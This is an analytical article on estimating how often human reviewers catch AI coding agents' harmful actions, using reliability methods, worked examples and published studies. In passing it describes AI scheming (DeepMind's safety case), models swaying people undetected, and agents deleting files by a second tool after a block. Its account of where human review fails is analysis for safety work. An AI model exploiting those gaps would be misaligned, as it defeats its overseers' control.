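# Applying human reliability analysis to people who oversee AI systems

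## What human reliability analysis measures and how it applies to checking AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a defined task under given conditions. Engineers first developed it for nuclear weapons assembly and reactor control rooms, and analysts have since applied it to oil production, air traffic control and other work where one slip can do a lot of damage. Its main output is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person fails at the task on one occasion. An HEP of 0.01 for closing a valve means the analyst expects operators to fail about once in a hundred attempts.

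Many companies now have a person check an AI system's work before it takes effect. For example, a programmer approves commands before a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) executes them, or a clerk reads an AI-drafted letter before it goes out. Anyone who checks, approves or monitors an AI system in this way is a reviewer. People who model AI risks often assume that the reviewer will catch the system's errors. HRA analysts have been asking similar questions about plant operators for sixty years, but their answers may not apply to how often reviewers catch AI errors.

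### Why a risk model needs a number for the reviewer

In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers map the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and assign a probability to each failure in them. They can usually base the probability that a pump fails on engineering knowledge. Some sequences also depend on what people do, and Boring explains in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (2012) that the calculation must then include the probability that the person fails.

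Boring and Gertman's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (2016), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), contains a typical case. A reactor has lost the water that normally carries its heat away, and the operators must start a backup form of cooling by hand. To complete its calculation, the risk model needs the probability that they will fail. It uses 0.006, or 0.04 if the reactor has also failed to shut itself down.

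A risk model for a reviewed AI system needs the same kind of entry:

harm per year = items per year × share harmful × miss probability × harm per miss

The miss probability is the chance that a reviewer fails to stop a harmful error that reaches them. It is the human error probability (HEP) of review. The catch rate is one minus the miss probability, or the share of these errors that the reviewer stops.

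In a hypothetical case, one reviewer works 250 shifts a year and approves or rejects 400 requests from a coding agent in the six working hours of each shift. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees 100,000 requests a year, 100 of them harmful. With a catch rate of 50%, 50 harmful requests get through, and review halves the harm. With a rate of 90%, 10 get through, and the harm is a tenth of what it would be without review. With a rate of 14%, 86 get through, and the 14% reduction in harm barely justifies the reviewer's salary.

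The oversight credit is the factor by which a risk model lowers the rate of harm to account for human review. When every error reaches a reviewer, the credit equals 1 divided by the probability that the reviewer misses an error, so the three catch rates above give credits of 2, 10 and 1.16. If a fifth of the harmful requests ran without anyone's approval, the credit would be only 5 even with a perfect reviewer.

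Credit rises slowly at low catch rates and very fast at high ones. In the invented case, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% stops only nine more harmful requests a year, but it raises the credit from 10 to 100. Overestimating the catch rate therefore matters most near the top of the scale. An estimate of 99% when the true rate is 90% understates the harm tenfold, while a larger overestimate, 50% when the true rate is 14%, understates it by a factor of only 1.7.

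### Where the methods came from

Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium in 1962 and followed it with a monograph, *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963). Boring recounts that Swain and his colleagues collected data on human performance through the rest of the decade, mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. By 1975, Swain had set out how to use THERP for nuclear power in WASH-1400, a US government study of reactor accident risk. The full THERP handbook came out in 1983, four years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and became central to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach to plant safety.

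Dozens of methods came after it. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (2009), written for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Bell and Holroyd identified 72 candidate tools and acronyms and judged 17 of them potentially useful for major industrial hazards. The best-known methods include the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), from 1986, and the NRC's SPAR-H, from 2005, a simplified method for cases that do not need a detailed assessment. Boring and Gertman's timeline lists the NRC's newer Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) under 2013. Boring describes SPAR-H as a descendant of THERP, while Bell and Holroyd trace it to HEART.

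In most of these methods, the analyst picks a standard HEP for the type of task and then adjusts it for the conditions in which people do the work, as Skogstad, Boring and Hayes summarise in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A condition that raises or lowers an HEP, such as time pressure, training or a badly designed display, is called a performance-shaping factor (PSF).

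HEART's multipliers are rules of thumb, and they can produce impossible probabilities. In *Human reliability analysis*, the industry group HPOG gives the example of a complex task that demands a high level of comprehension and skill, for which HEART's average failure probability is 0.16. Time pressure can multiply that by up to 11, which gives 1.76. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the analyst writes 1 and treats failure as certain.

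The starting value matters at least as much as the multipliers. Boring puts nominal HEPs for skilled actions at roughly 0.001 to 0.01. Before any adjustment for conditions, an analyst who used 0.01 for the coding-agent reviewer would assign a credit of 100, while one who used HEART's 0.16 would assign about 6. Both starting values come from respectable methods, but neither describes people checking the output of an AI system.

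Some evidence suggests that the methods work in the settings they were designed for. Bell and Holroyd report an independent validation from 1997 in which THERP, HEART and a third method all reached a reasonable level of accuracy and none outperformed the others. The objections concern what the estimates leave out. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, complain that the early methods treated a person much like any other component. But people can notice their own mistakes and recover. They can also make several safeguards fail together, as when two members of a team each assume that the other has checked. Adhikari and colleagues think HRA is probably most useful for helping designers find and rank weak points, and they warn that people who rely on the final probability tend to believe it too much. An oversight credit is the inverse of such a probability, so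 the warning applies fully to it.

### Hits, misses and false calls

A miss probability covers only harmful requests, but a reviewer can also make mistakes on sound ones. Rejecting a harmful request is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Rejecting a sound request is a false call, and approving it is a correct pass. Because the catch rate doesn't count false calls, a reviewer who rejects every request has a catch rate of 100% despite being useless.

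Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical treatment of judgements like these. A simple model assumes that every request arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, which is low on average for sound requests and higher for harmful ones. Suspicion varies within each group, following a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, and it expresses how well the reviewer can tell harmful requests from sound ones. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer decides to reject a request.

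The arithmetic below is for the invented case, which has 100 harmful and 99,900 sound requests a year. The criterion is measured in standard deviations above the average suspicion that a sound request raises.

| Sensitivity | Criterion | Harmful requests caught | Sound requests rejected | Oversight credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84 | about 15,850 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | about 2,270 | 2 |
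| 3 | 2 | 84 | about 2,270 | 6.3 |

With a sensitivity of 2, catching 84 harmful requests means turning down about 63 sound ones every shift. The programmers waiting for those approvals will complain, which gives the reviewer a reason to be more lenient. If the criterion drifts from 1 to 2, false calls fall to about nine a shift and the credit drops from 6.3 to 2, even though the reviewer can recognise trouble as well as before. Telling the reviewer to be stricter would reverse the drift but bring the false calls back. Raising sensitivity to 3 with the criterion still at 2, perhaps through better displays or more training, recovers the lost catches without adding false calls.

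### What changes when the thing watched is an AI system

The most obvious difference is volume. The reviewer in the hypothetical case has 54 seconds per request, assuming no breaks. A company can start more copies of an agent in minutes, but it cannot hire and train reviewers that quickly.

An agent can also finish a long series of actions before a person has understood the first, so review after the fact may come too late to prevent anything. When people have limited time to respond, HRA analysts can use the time-reliability correlation, a curve that gives the probability that people have not yet responded as a function of the time available.

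A language model's fluency can also make its errors harder to detect. When a colleague reasons carelessly, the writing is often careless too, and an experienced checker learns to slow down when they see it. A model can present a wrong command with the same tidy formatting and confident explanation as a right one. In signal detection terms, the two bell curves move closer together and sensitivity falls. The checker can make up for this with a stricter criterion, but only by making more false calls.

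Finally, many copies of an AI system can make the same mistake, because they run on the same weights (the numbers set in training). Suppose the reviewer's miss probability is 10%. If the 100 harmful requests in a year are all different and the reviewer judges each one independently, about 10 get through, give or take 3. If all 100 are the same error, and the reviewer either recognises it every time or never does, there is a 90% chance that none get through and a 10% chance that all do. The average is still 10, so the harm equation gives the same answer in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to a company that could survive 10 bad commands and not 100. Real deployments presumably fall between the two. HRA has dealt with linked failures since THERP, which includes an adjustment for dependence between one human error and the next, but the analyst has to know that the link exists.

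Skogstad and colleagues also see problems with fitting AI into the existing methods. Analysts could treat it as part of an existing PSF, such as software interface quality, task complexity or operator training, but the values for those factors were set before anyone had such systems in mind. If an AI system keeps learning, any analysis of it can also soon be out of date. They are especially wary of jobs in which people very rarely act but must take control when something goes wrong, because analysts can easily be too optimistic about them. The coding-agent reviewer acts all day but meets a harmful request only once every two and a half shifts on average, so much of the same concern applies.

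### The dispute over DeepMind's safety case

AI developers already rely on human oversight when they argue that their systems are safe. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Part of the argument is that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. An AI system under comparable oversight would therefore need the stealth of a top human to do severe harm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show that level of stealth in DeepMind's tests.

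Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise its clarity but present three counter-cases, one of which is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without justifying it. They point to disasters that ordinary controls failed to prevent even though no stealth was involved. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Such examples show that ordinary oversight has a miss probability above zero, but they help little in estimating it because they don't include a count of the harmful changes that the same controls stopped.

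The objections specific to AI are stronger. Barrett and colleagues argue that AI systems can act faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically review, and that copies sharing the same weights can fail together. They expect commercial pressure to weaken review further, as companies relax permission checks to save time and reviewers come to trust the system. DeepMind had itself listed several of these differences as possible flaws in its argument, but did not resolve them. Barrett and colleagues also report that in DeepMind's own tests, current models could sway human decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. Those tests measured persuasion more than routine checking, so the figure cannot be used as the miss probability of an approval queue, but it hardly supports giving human review a high credit.

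The premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm amounts to a claim of a very low miss probability, and the critics found no formal threat modelling, case studies or empirical evidence to support it. They do not claim that severe harm will occur, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. Their own counter-case lists the ways in which review fails but does not estimate how often it does. Nobody could have made that estimate from what DeepMind published, because DeepMind did not specify who the reviewers are, what they have the authority to block or how quickly they can step in.

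## Describing the reviewer's task and its ways of failing

HRA analysts settle the questions that DeepMind's safety case left open, such as who the reviewers are and what they can block, before they estimate probabilities. In the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), they begin by writing a narrative of the scenario, identifying the important human actions and defining failure for each. They then break the actions into tasks before estimating how likely failure is. A description of a reviewer's task has to state what the reviewer must do, by when, and what counts as failure.

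The coding-agent reviewer can serve as a worked example. Programmers at a software company set tasks for a coding agent. Before running each command, the agent sends a request to the reviewer and waits. The reviewer sees the command, the agent's reason for it and the task the programmer set, and clicks approve or reject. As before, the reviewer handles 400 requests in a six-hour shift, of which 0.4 are harmful on average, or 100 a year. About two shifts in three contain no harmful requests, so a reviewer who approved everything would make no mistakes on most days.

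A request counts as harmful if it would destroy data, leak a secret or damage a system in a way that the programmer did not ask for. The reviewer fails by approving a harmful request. Because the agent waits for an answer, no single request has a deadline, but the reviewer still has to get through the queue by the end of the shift. If requests ran automatically after a minute without an answer, the reviewer would also fail by not rejecting a harmful one in time.

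The definition also has to cover what happens after a rejection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In some of the reports, the software blocked a deletion through one tool and the agent deleted the file through another. If this happened in the worked case, the reviewer could reject the first request and the file would still be lost, because the second route never came up for approval. Modeling that route separately is cleaner than counting it as the reviewer's miss, since training the reviewer would not close it.

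### When the reviewer gets involved

The reviewer in the worked case approves actions before they happen. Other reviewers watch an agent live, answer flags (signals from software that a case needs human review) or audit the record afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar list based on interviews with developers. That list also includes live monitoring and later review, but it has limits set in advance and joint planning with the agent instead of approvals and flags.

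The later a person gets involved, the less harm they can still prevent.

| Position | What the reviewer can still prevent | What gets past even a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approving before an action | Any harm that the request reveals, including permanent harm | Actions that need no approval, and effects that the request does not show |
| Watching live | The rest of a harmful sequence | The first steps, and anything that finishes before the person can react |
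| Answering a flag | Harm in flagged cases, if the software pauses the action or the person reacts in time | Everything that the software fails to flag |
| Auditing afterwards | Repeats of the error, and damage that people can still reverse | Leaked secrets and permanent losses |

How well live monitoring works depends heavily on how quickly the harm happens. Knight Capital's faulty code traded for 45 minutes, which in principle gave people time to step in. A coding agent can delete a directory in less than a second, so someone watching it could mostly only prevent further deletions.

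The value of an audit depends on how much of the damage people can undo. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could judge this, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. If those shares held for a company's own agents, and repair counted as prevention, a perfect auditor would still leave 40% of the harmful cases, so the credit for auditing would be at most 2.5. The true share of permanent losses may be lower, because people are probably more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute.

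An auditor can also reduce future harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study the system's aggregate behaviour and then retrain or redesign it. They add a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. In the harm equation, real-time oversight lowers the miss probability now, while systemic oversight lowers the share of requests that are harmful in later months. An analyst who lowered the miss probability to account for both would be assigning the audit's effect to the wrong term.

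### The steps between a harmful request and a rejection

The NRC divides the mental work behind a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. If a person fails at any of these functions that the task requires, they fail at the task. The reviewer in the worked case acts alone, so coordination would matter only if they had to pass doubtful requests to a security team.

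One report that Zhong and colleagues collected shows how the other four apply. An agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems, a tilde that isn't quoted or escaped in a command stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that whole directory. Suppose this command had gone to the reviewer first.

The reviewer must first notice the tilde. According to the NRC, detection begins with a mental model of what to look for, so a reviewer who has never thought about stray symbols in delete commands may miss this one. The reviewer must next understand that the command would remove the home directory, and that the programmer wanted to remove only one file. They must then decide to reject the request, even though a programmer is waiting and most odd-looking commands turn out to be fine. Finally, they must click the right button on the right request, and the click must stop the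 command.

Engineers draw such a sequence as an event tree, a diagram that splits into success and failure at every step. This tree begins with a harmful request and has four splits. On each failure branch the command runs and the files are lost, and only the path with four successes ends in a rejection. The miss probability is therefore:

miss probability = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − a)

Here d, u, c and a are the probabilities of failing to detect, understand, choose correctly and act, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each were 5%, the miss probability would be about 18.5% and the credit about 5.4. A credit of 100 would require a failure rate of about 0.25% at every step. The weakest step also limits the credit: if the reviewer overlooks the tilde half the time, the credit can't exceed 2, however good they are at the other steps.

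Splitting up the task helps because different conditions cause errors at different steps. A tired reviewer may skim past the tilde, while a new one may see it and not know what it does. Better training would help the new reviewer much more than the tired one.

The tree slightly overstates the risk of failure in approval queues, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a command may reject it for that reason and so stop the harm. The analyst can add a branch for this, but the description should also include the false calls that the same habit will produce when reviewers don't understand sound commands.

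### Checking whether the reviewer could succeed at all

Before estimating any of these probabilities, the analyst should check that the reviewer can succeed. The reviewer must see evidence that would reveal the harm, have the competence and time to interpret it, and have the authority and the means to stop the action. If any of these conditions is not met, the miss probability is 1, however well the others are met. The review then earns no credit, and the risk model divides the harm by 1.

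These questions overlap with the conditions that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the risk and how to reduce it (which they call epistemic access), self-control, and fitting intentions. Someone who only observes a system lacks causal power, as does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or making decisions that the workplace ignores by default. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. In the paper's example, a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles finds the work so dull that their mind inevitably wanders.

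The four questions do not cover fitting intentions, but these matter too. A reviewer whose manager praises fast approvals may have the evidence, competence, time and authority to reject a harmful request and still not want to. Giving no credit for the review in that case would be too harsh, since the reviewer may still reject the most obvious dangers. The analyst can instead account for the incentive when estimating the probability of a wrong decision.

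Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can instead make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Their framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An oversight credit measures something similar but covers only likelihood. The most demanding form of oversight they describe also requires people to leave sound outputs alone, so a reviewer who makes many false calls would not meet its requirements.

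Many real approval prompts don't give reviewers the evidence they need. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, the software approved actions automatically, in some cases because users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, and a few reports involved both. For instance, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A command to build a program looks the same whether or not one of its components has been rigged to steal the user's login keys.

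We can't calculate a miss probability from these counts because the reports don't include the harmful requests that users rejected. But the counts show that a single reviewer can pass the test for some harms and fail it for others. If 10 of the 100 harmful requests in the worked case hid their effects inside a script the reviewer couldn't open, the reviewer would earn a credit of only 10 even by catching the other 90.

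The reviewer also needs to know what the programmer wanted. In 76 of the reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. A delete command looks much the same whether or not the user asked for it, so the reviewer can catch the mistake only by checking the original instruction. Programmers who supervise their own agents already know what they asked for, but a central reviewer doesn't, so the screen in the worked case includes the task.

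The designs of current products suggest that reviewers often have little evidence to judge from. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask people for approval while the agent is working. Most of the 15 ask about single commands or calls. Some prompts give no context for the action, while others show the raw command, which a technical user may be able to judge. More informative displays, such as a summary of the agent's plan or a line-by-line comparison of file changes, accompany rarer kinds of approval. Users can often also approve similar future actions in advance, so those actions no longer reach a reviewer.

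Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation and did not measure how often people catch errors. They say approval prompts provide strong security guarantees because every sensitive action waits for consent, but they also complain that users become "OK-button machines". The guarantee depends on whether the prompt shows reviewers what they need to judge the action. If a person approves a setup script without seeing its contents, the prompt only delays the script by a few seconds.

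The EU's AI Act sets similar conditions for high-risk AI, which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg summarises in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Article 14 requires human oversight while the system is in use, so an audit after the fact would not be enough. The oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy, and allow a person to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains few specifications for technical design, so the developer has to work out which oversight measures are appropriate.

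Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The article does not set a minimum catch rate. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

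## Choosing a starting catch rate

After describing the reviewer's task, an analyst can take a starting catch rate from an HRA table or from a measurement of people doing similar work. The coding-agent reviewer would miss about 1 of the year's 100 harmful requests based on SPAR-H's standard values, but 86 based on the result of the closest experiment.

### Values from the HRA tables

SPAR-H, the NRC's simplified method, has only two starting error probabilities. Boring and Gertman give them as 0.01 for diagnosis, such as working out whether to start a pump, and 0.001 for action, such as restoring a failed pump. If a task involves both, the analyst adds the two. The reviewer has to judge a request and then click a button, so an analyst who made no adjustments would estimate an error probability of 0.011, which gives a catch rate of 98.9% and an oversight credit of 91.

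The analyst can then adjust each value for eight performance-shaping factors. When three or more of them are unfavourable, SPAR-H uses a formula that keeps the result below 1, which HEART's simple multiplication does not:

adjusted HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

N is the starting value and M is the product of the multipliers. Suppose an analyst decides that the reviewer has barely adequate time (a multiplier of 10), a poor screen (10) and highly complex requests (5). M is then 500, and the HEP for diagnosis rises from 0.01 to 0.83. SPAR-H can therefore produce a very high miss probability only if the analyst already thinks the conditions are bad. A second analyst who rated all three as normal would keep 0.01. For diagnosis alone, the first analyst would assign a credit of 1.2 and the second a credit of 100.

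The starting values also describe a different kind of work. In a typical reactor scenario, alarms have already alerted the operators to a problem, and they have procedures and simulator training to help them respond. The reviewer gets no alarm, and the one harmful request in every 1,000 looks like the 999 sound ones.

Checking someone else's work is closer to the reviewer's job. THERP treats it as a form of recovery, meaning anything that catches an error before it does damage. If an operator might leave a valve in the wrong position, the analyst multiplies the probability of that mistake by the probability that a checker misses it. The harm equation treats an AI system's errors the same way. Swain's simplified version of THERP from the mid-1980s, the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program (ASEP), sets the probability that an error goes uncorrected at 0.1. An analyst who borrowed that number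 would give the reviewer a catch rate of 90% and a credit of 10.

Even 90% may be too high if the checker depends on the person they are checking. SPAR-H raises the probability of a second failure when, for example, the same crew does both tasks close together in time and without new cues. If P is the failure probability without dependence, it becomes (1 + 6P)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + P)/2 for high dependence. Starting from 0.011, the reviewer's miss probability would be 0.15 with moderate dependence, for a credit of 6.6, or 0.51 with high dependence, for a credit of 2. An analyst could argue for high dependence if the reviewer can rely only on the agent's explanation. But the formulas describe one human error following another, so applying them to an agent's error is only an analogy.

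Many of these tables are also based on little data. In the draft NRC report *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write that many conventional HRA methods were developed without strong data. They say the resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions, and that many of the methods also lack data for emerging technologies such as digital controls. They responded by collecting measurements of human error from nuclear plants and other workplaces. For AI review, the most relevant measurement so far comes from a company that sells a coding agent.

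### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

Anthropic develops the Claude language models and a coding agent called Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands before running them. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

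A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was studying their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

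The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' result gives an oversight credit of 1.16, and the classifier's gives about 9. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because with this many testers it is only about two percentage points either way on the human figure.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so both stopped 137 and 110 got past both. If people behaved the same way when placed behind the classifier, they would cut its misses from 116 to 110, a credit of about 1.05. This is lower than the testers' 1.16 because the testers mostly caught commands that the classifier would have blocked anyway.

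Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, presumably because their attention had faded. The classifier's rate stayed flat. At 54 seconds per request, the reviewer in the worked case would reach the fiftieth request after 45 minutes. If the 17% rate held for the first 50 requests of a shift and the 5% rate for the other 350, the average would be 6.5%. This estimate is rough because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

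### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and a low score for human review supports that argument. The outside vendor recorded the approvals, so counting errors are less of a concern than the choice of test.

The catch rate depends heavily on which commands people and classifiers have to catch. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that one version of the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Those miss rates correspond to credits of about 18 and 6 for the same software. Human catch rates probably vary with the type of error too.

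The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, but many dangerous commands in real use are harder to recognise. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the local copies. A reviewer could easily mistake that for ordinary tidying. People might catch fewer than 13.6% of errors like this.

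Other features of the experiment could have made the testers look worse than real reviewers. They were not protecting their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. Someone guarding a company's customer database has more reason to look closely. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

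Even a large correction would leave the credit far below the table values. If half of the 910 testers who approved the dangerous command would have rejected it on their own machines, the catch rate would rise to 57% and the credit to 2.3, compared with 10 from ASEP and 91 from SPAR-H.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment also can't show how much individuals differ. Everyone might have a 13.6% chance of noticing such a command, or about one person in seven might notice nearly all of them and the rest none. The average would be the same, but in the second case a company with a single reviewer could have a very good one or a useless one, and would have to test that person several times to find out which.

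Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That ratio of 2.6 is smaller than in the experiment, where people missed 7.8 times as many commands as the classifier did. It may be smaller because real users are more careful than the testers, or because people who choose manual approval give their agents different work. The flagged sessions can't provide a catch rate, because they don't show how many harmful actions the agents attempted in each group.

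### What approval rates and surveys can add

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. The figure is weak evidence on its own. In the worked case, 99.9% of requests are sound, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. A reviewer who approved 97% would reject 12 requests a shift, and those 12 could include every harmful request or none.

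Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they engage with some of what the agent shows them. But a user can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so 39% isn't a catch rate either.

Combining the 3% figure with the experiment gives an estimate of how well the testers could tell harmful requests from sound ones. Anthropic gives no false-call rate for the testers, but suppose they rejected sound prompts about as often as ordinary users reject prompts of any kind. In the signal detection model, catching 13.6% of harmful requests while rejecting 3% of sound ones implies a sensitivity of about 0.8. At that low sensitivity, a reviewer would have to reject about 22% of the sound requests, or 87 a shift, to catch half of the harmful ones. Telling people to be stricter would therefore raise the catch rate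 but also make them reject many more sound requests. The estimate is rough because it mixes two groups of people.

The usage data also show that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, so no prompts appear. If harmful requests were spread evenly across sessions and nobody switched modes partway through, even perfect reviewers would earn a credit of only 4. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of the harmful requests they saw would earn a credit of 1.11.

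Surveys can help explain who reviews carefully, but they can't measure how much people catch. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

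Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly more careful with its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). People working on safety-critical systems also reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven action types.

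These are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. The percentages therefore can't be used as miss probabilities in a risk model. They do weaken the case for raising the starting value on the grounds that a company's reviewers are experienced, know the risks and take care over code. Half of the respondents also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, so even code review may deserve less credit than it seems to.

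### Choosing between a table value and a measured one

The candidate starting values would have very different effects in the worked case:

| Source of the value | Task it describes | Miss probability | Credit | Harmful requests approved per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H, diagnosis plus action | Working out what is wrong in a plant and responding | 0.011 | 91 | 1 |
| ASEP, failed recovery | Correcting an error in plant work | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
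| Experiment, all testers | Spotting a clearly dangerous command among routine prompts | 0.864 | 1.16 | 86 |
| Experiment, after 50 or more prompts | The same, late in a session | about 0.95 | 1.05 | 95 |

A measurement of the company's own reviewers doing their normal work should take priority over all of these. Without one, the analyst should use a measurement from a similar task, and turn to a table only if its task resembles the reviewers' own. A close match matters more than the method's reputation. For the coding-agent reviewer, the experiment is a much closer match than a control room, because both the experiment and the reviewer's job involve approving an agent's commands from a stream of mostly harmless prompts.

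A table value may suit other kinds of review. For example, a trained engineer might receive an alarm that an agent has started deleting production data, and have a written procedure for shutting the agent down and plenty of time to follow it. That is fairly close to plant diagnosis, so 0.01 would be a defensible starting value for the engineer's response, though it would not cover an alarm that fails to sound. Table values can also be used for single steps of the event tree. SPAR-H's 0.001 for an action is reasonable for clicking the wrong button after deciding correctly, and it makes almost no difference when the reviewer misses most harmful requests at an earlier step.

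If no measurement or table fits well, the analyst can run the risk model with both a low and a high catch rate. THERP includes a similar check, in which the analyst varies the probabilities to see how the result changes. If the deployment is acceptable with a credit of 1.16, the exact catch rate doesn't matter much. If it is acceptable only with a credit of 10, the company should test its reviewers with planted errors before relying on them, and use the lower credit until it has the results.

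The choice also affects which adjustments the analyst needs to make. SPAR-H's values assume normal conditions, so the analyst has to adjust them for time pressure, poor displays and so on. The experimental value already reflects the conditions in which the testers worked, so the analyst should adjust it only for differences between the experiment and the job. Multiplying it for monotonous prompts, which the testers also faced, would count the same problem twice.

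The worked case therefore starts with a catch rate of 14%, which gives a miss probability of 0.86 and a credit of 1.16. An analyst who plans to adjust separately for shift length should start from the early-session rate of 17% instead, because the 14% average already includes some tired testers.

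## Estimating whether the reviewer has enough time

The reviewer in the worked case has an average of 54 seconds for each request. Some requests take longer than that to judge, so a reviewer who keeps to an even pace will sometimes have to move on before reaching a decision. HRA analysts estimate how often this happens with a time-reliability correlation, a curve that shows the probability that nobody has responded yet. The probability is 1 when a problem appears and falls towards 0 as people get more time.

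### THERP's diagnosis curve

THERP uses such a curve for diagnosis. Boring, Shirley and colleagues (2014) explain in *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* that the curve is based on the assumption that diagnosis times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, so most crews finish fairly quickly but a few take much longer. If a second abnormal event occurs, the analyst allows ten extra minutes to diagnose it.

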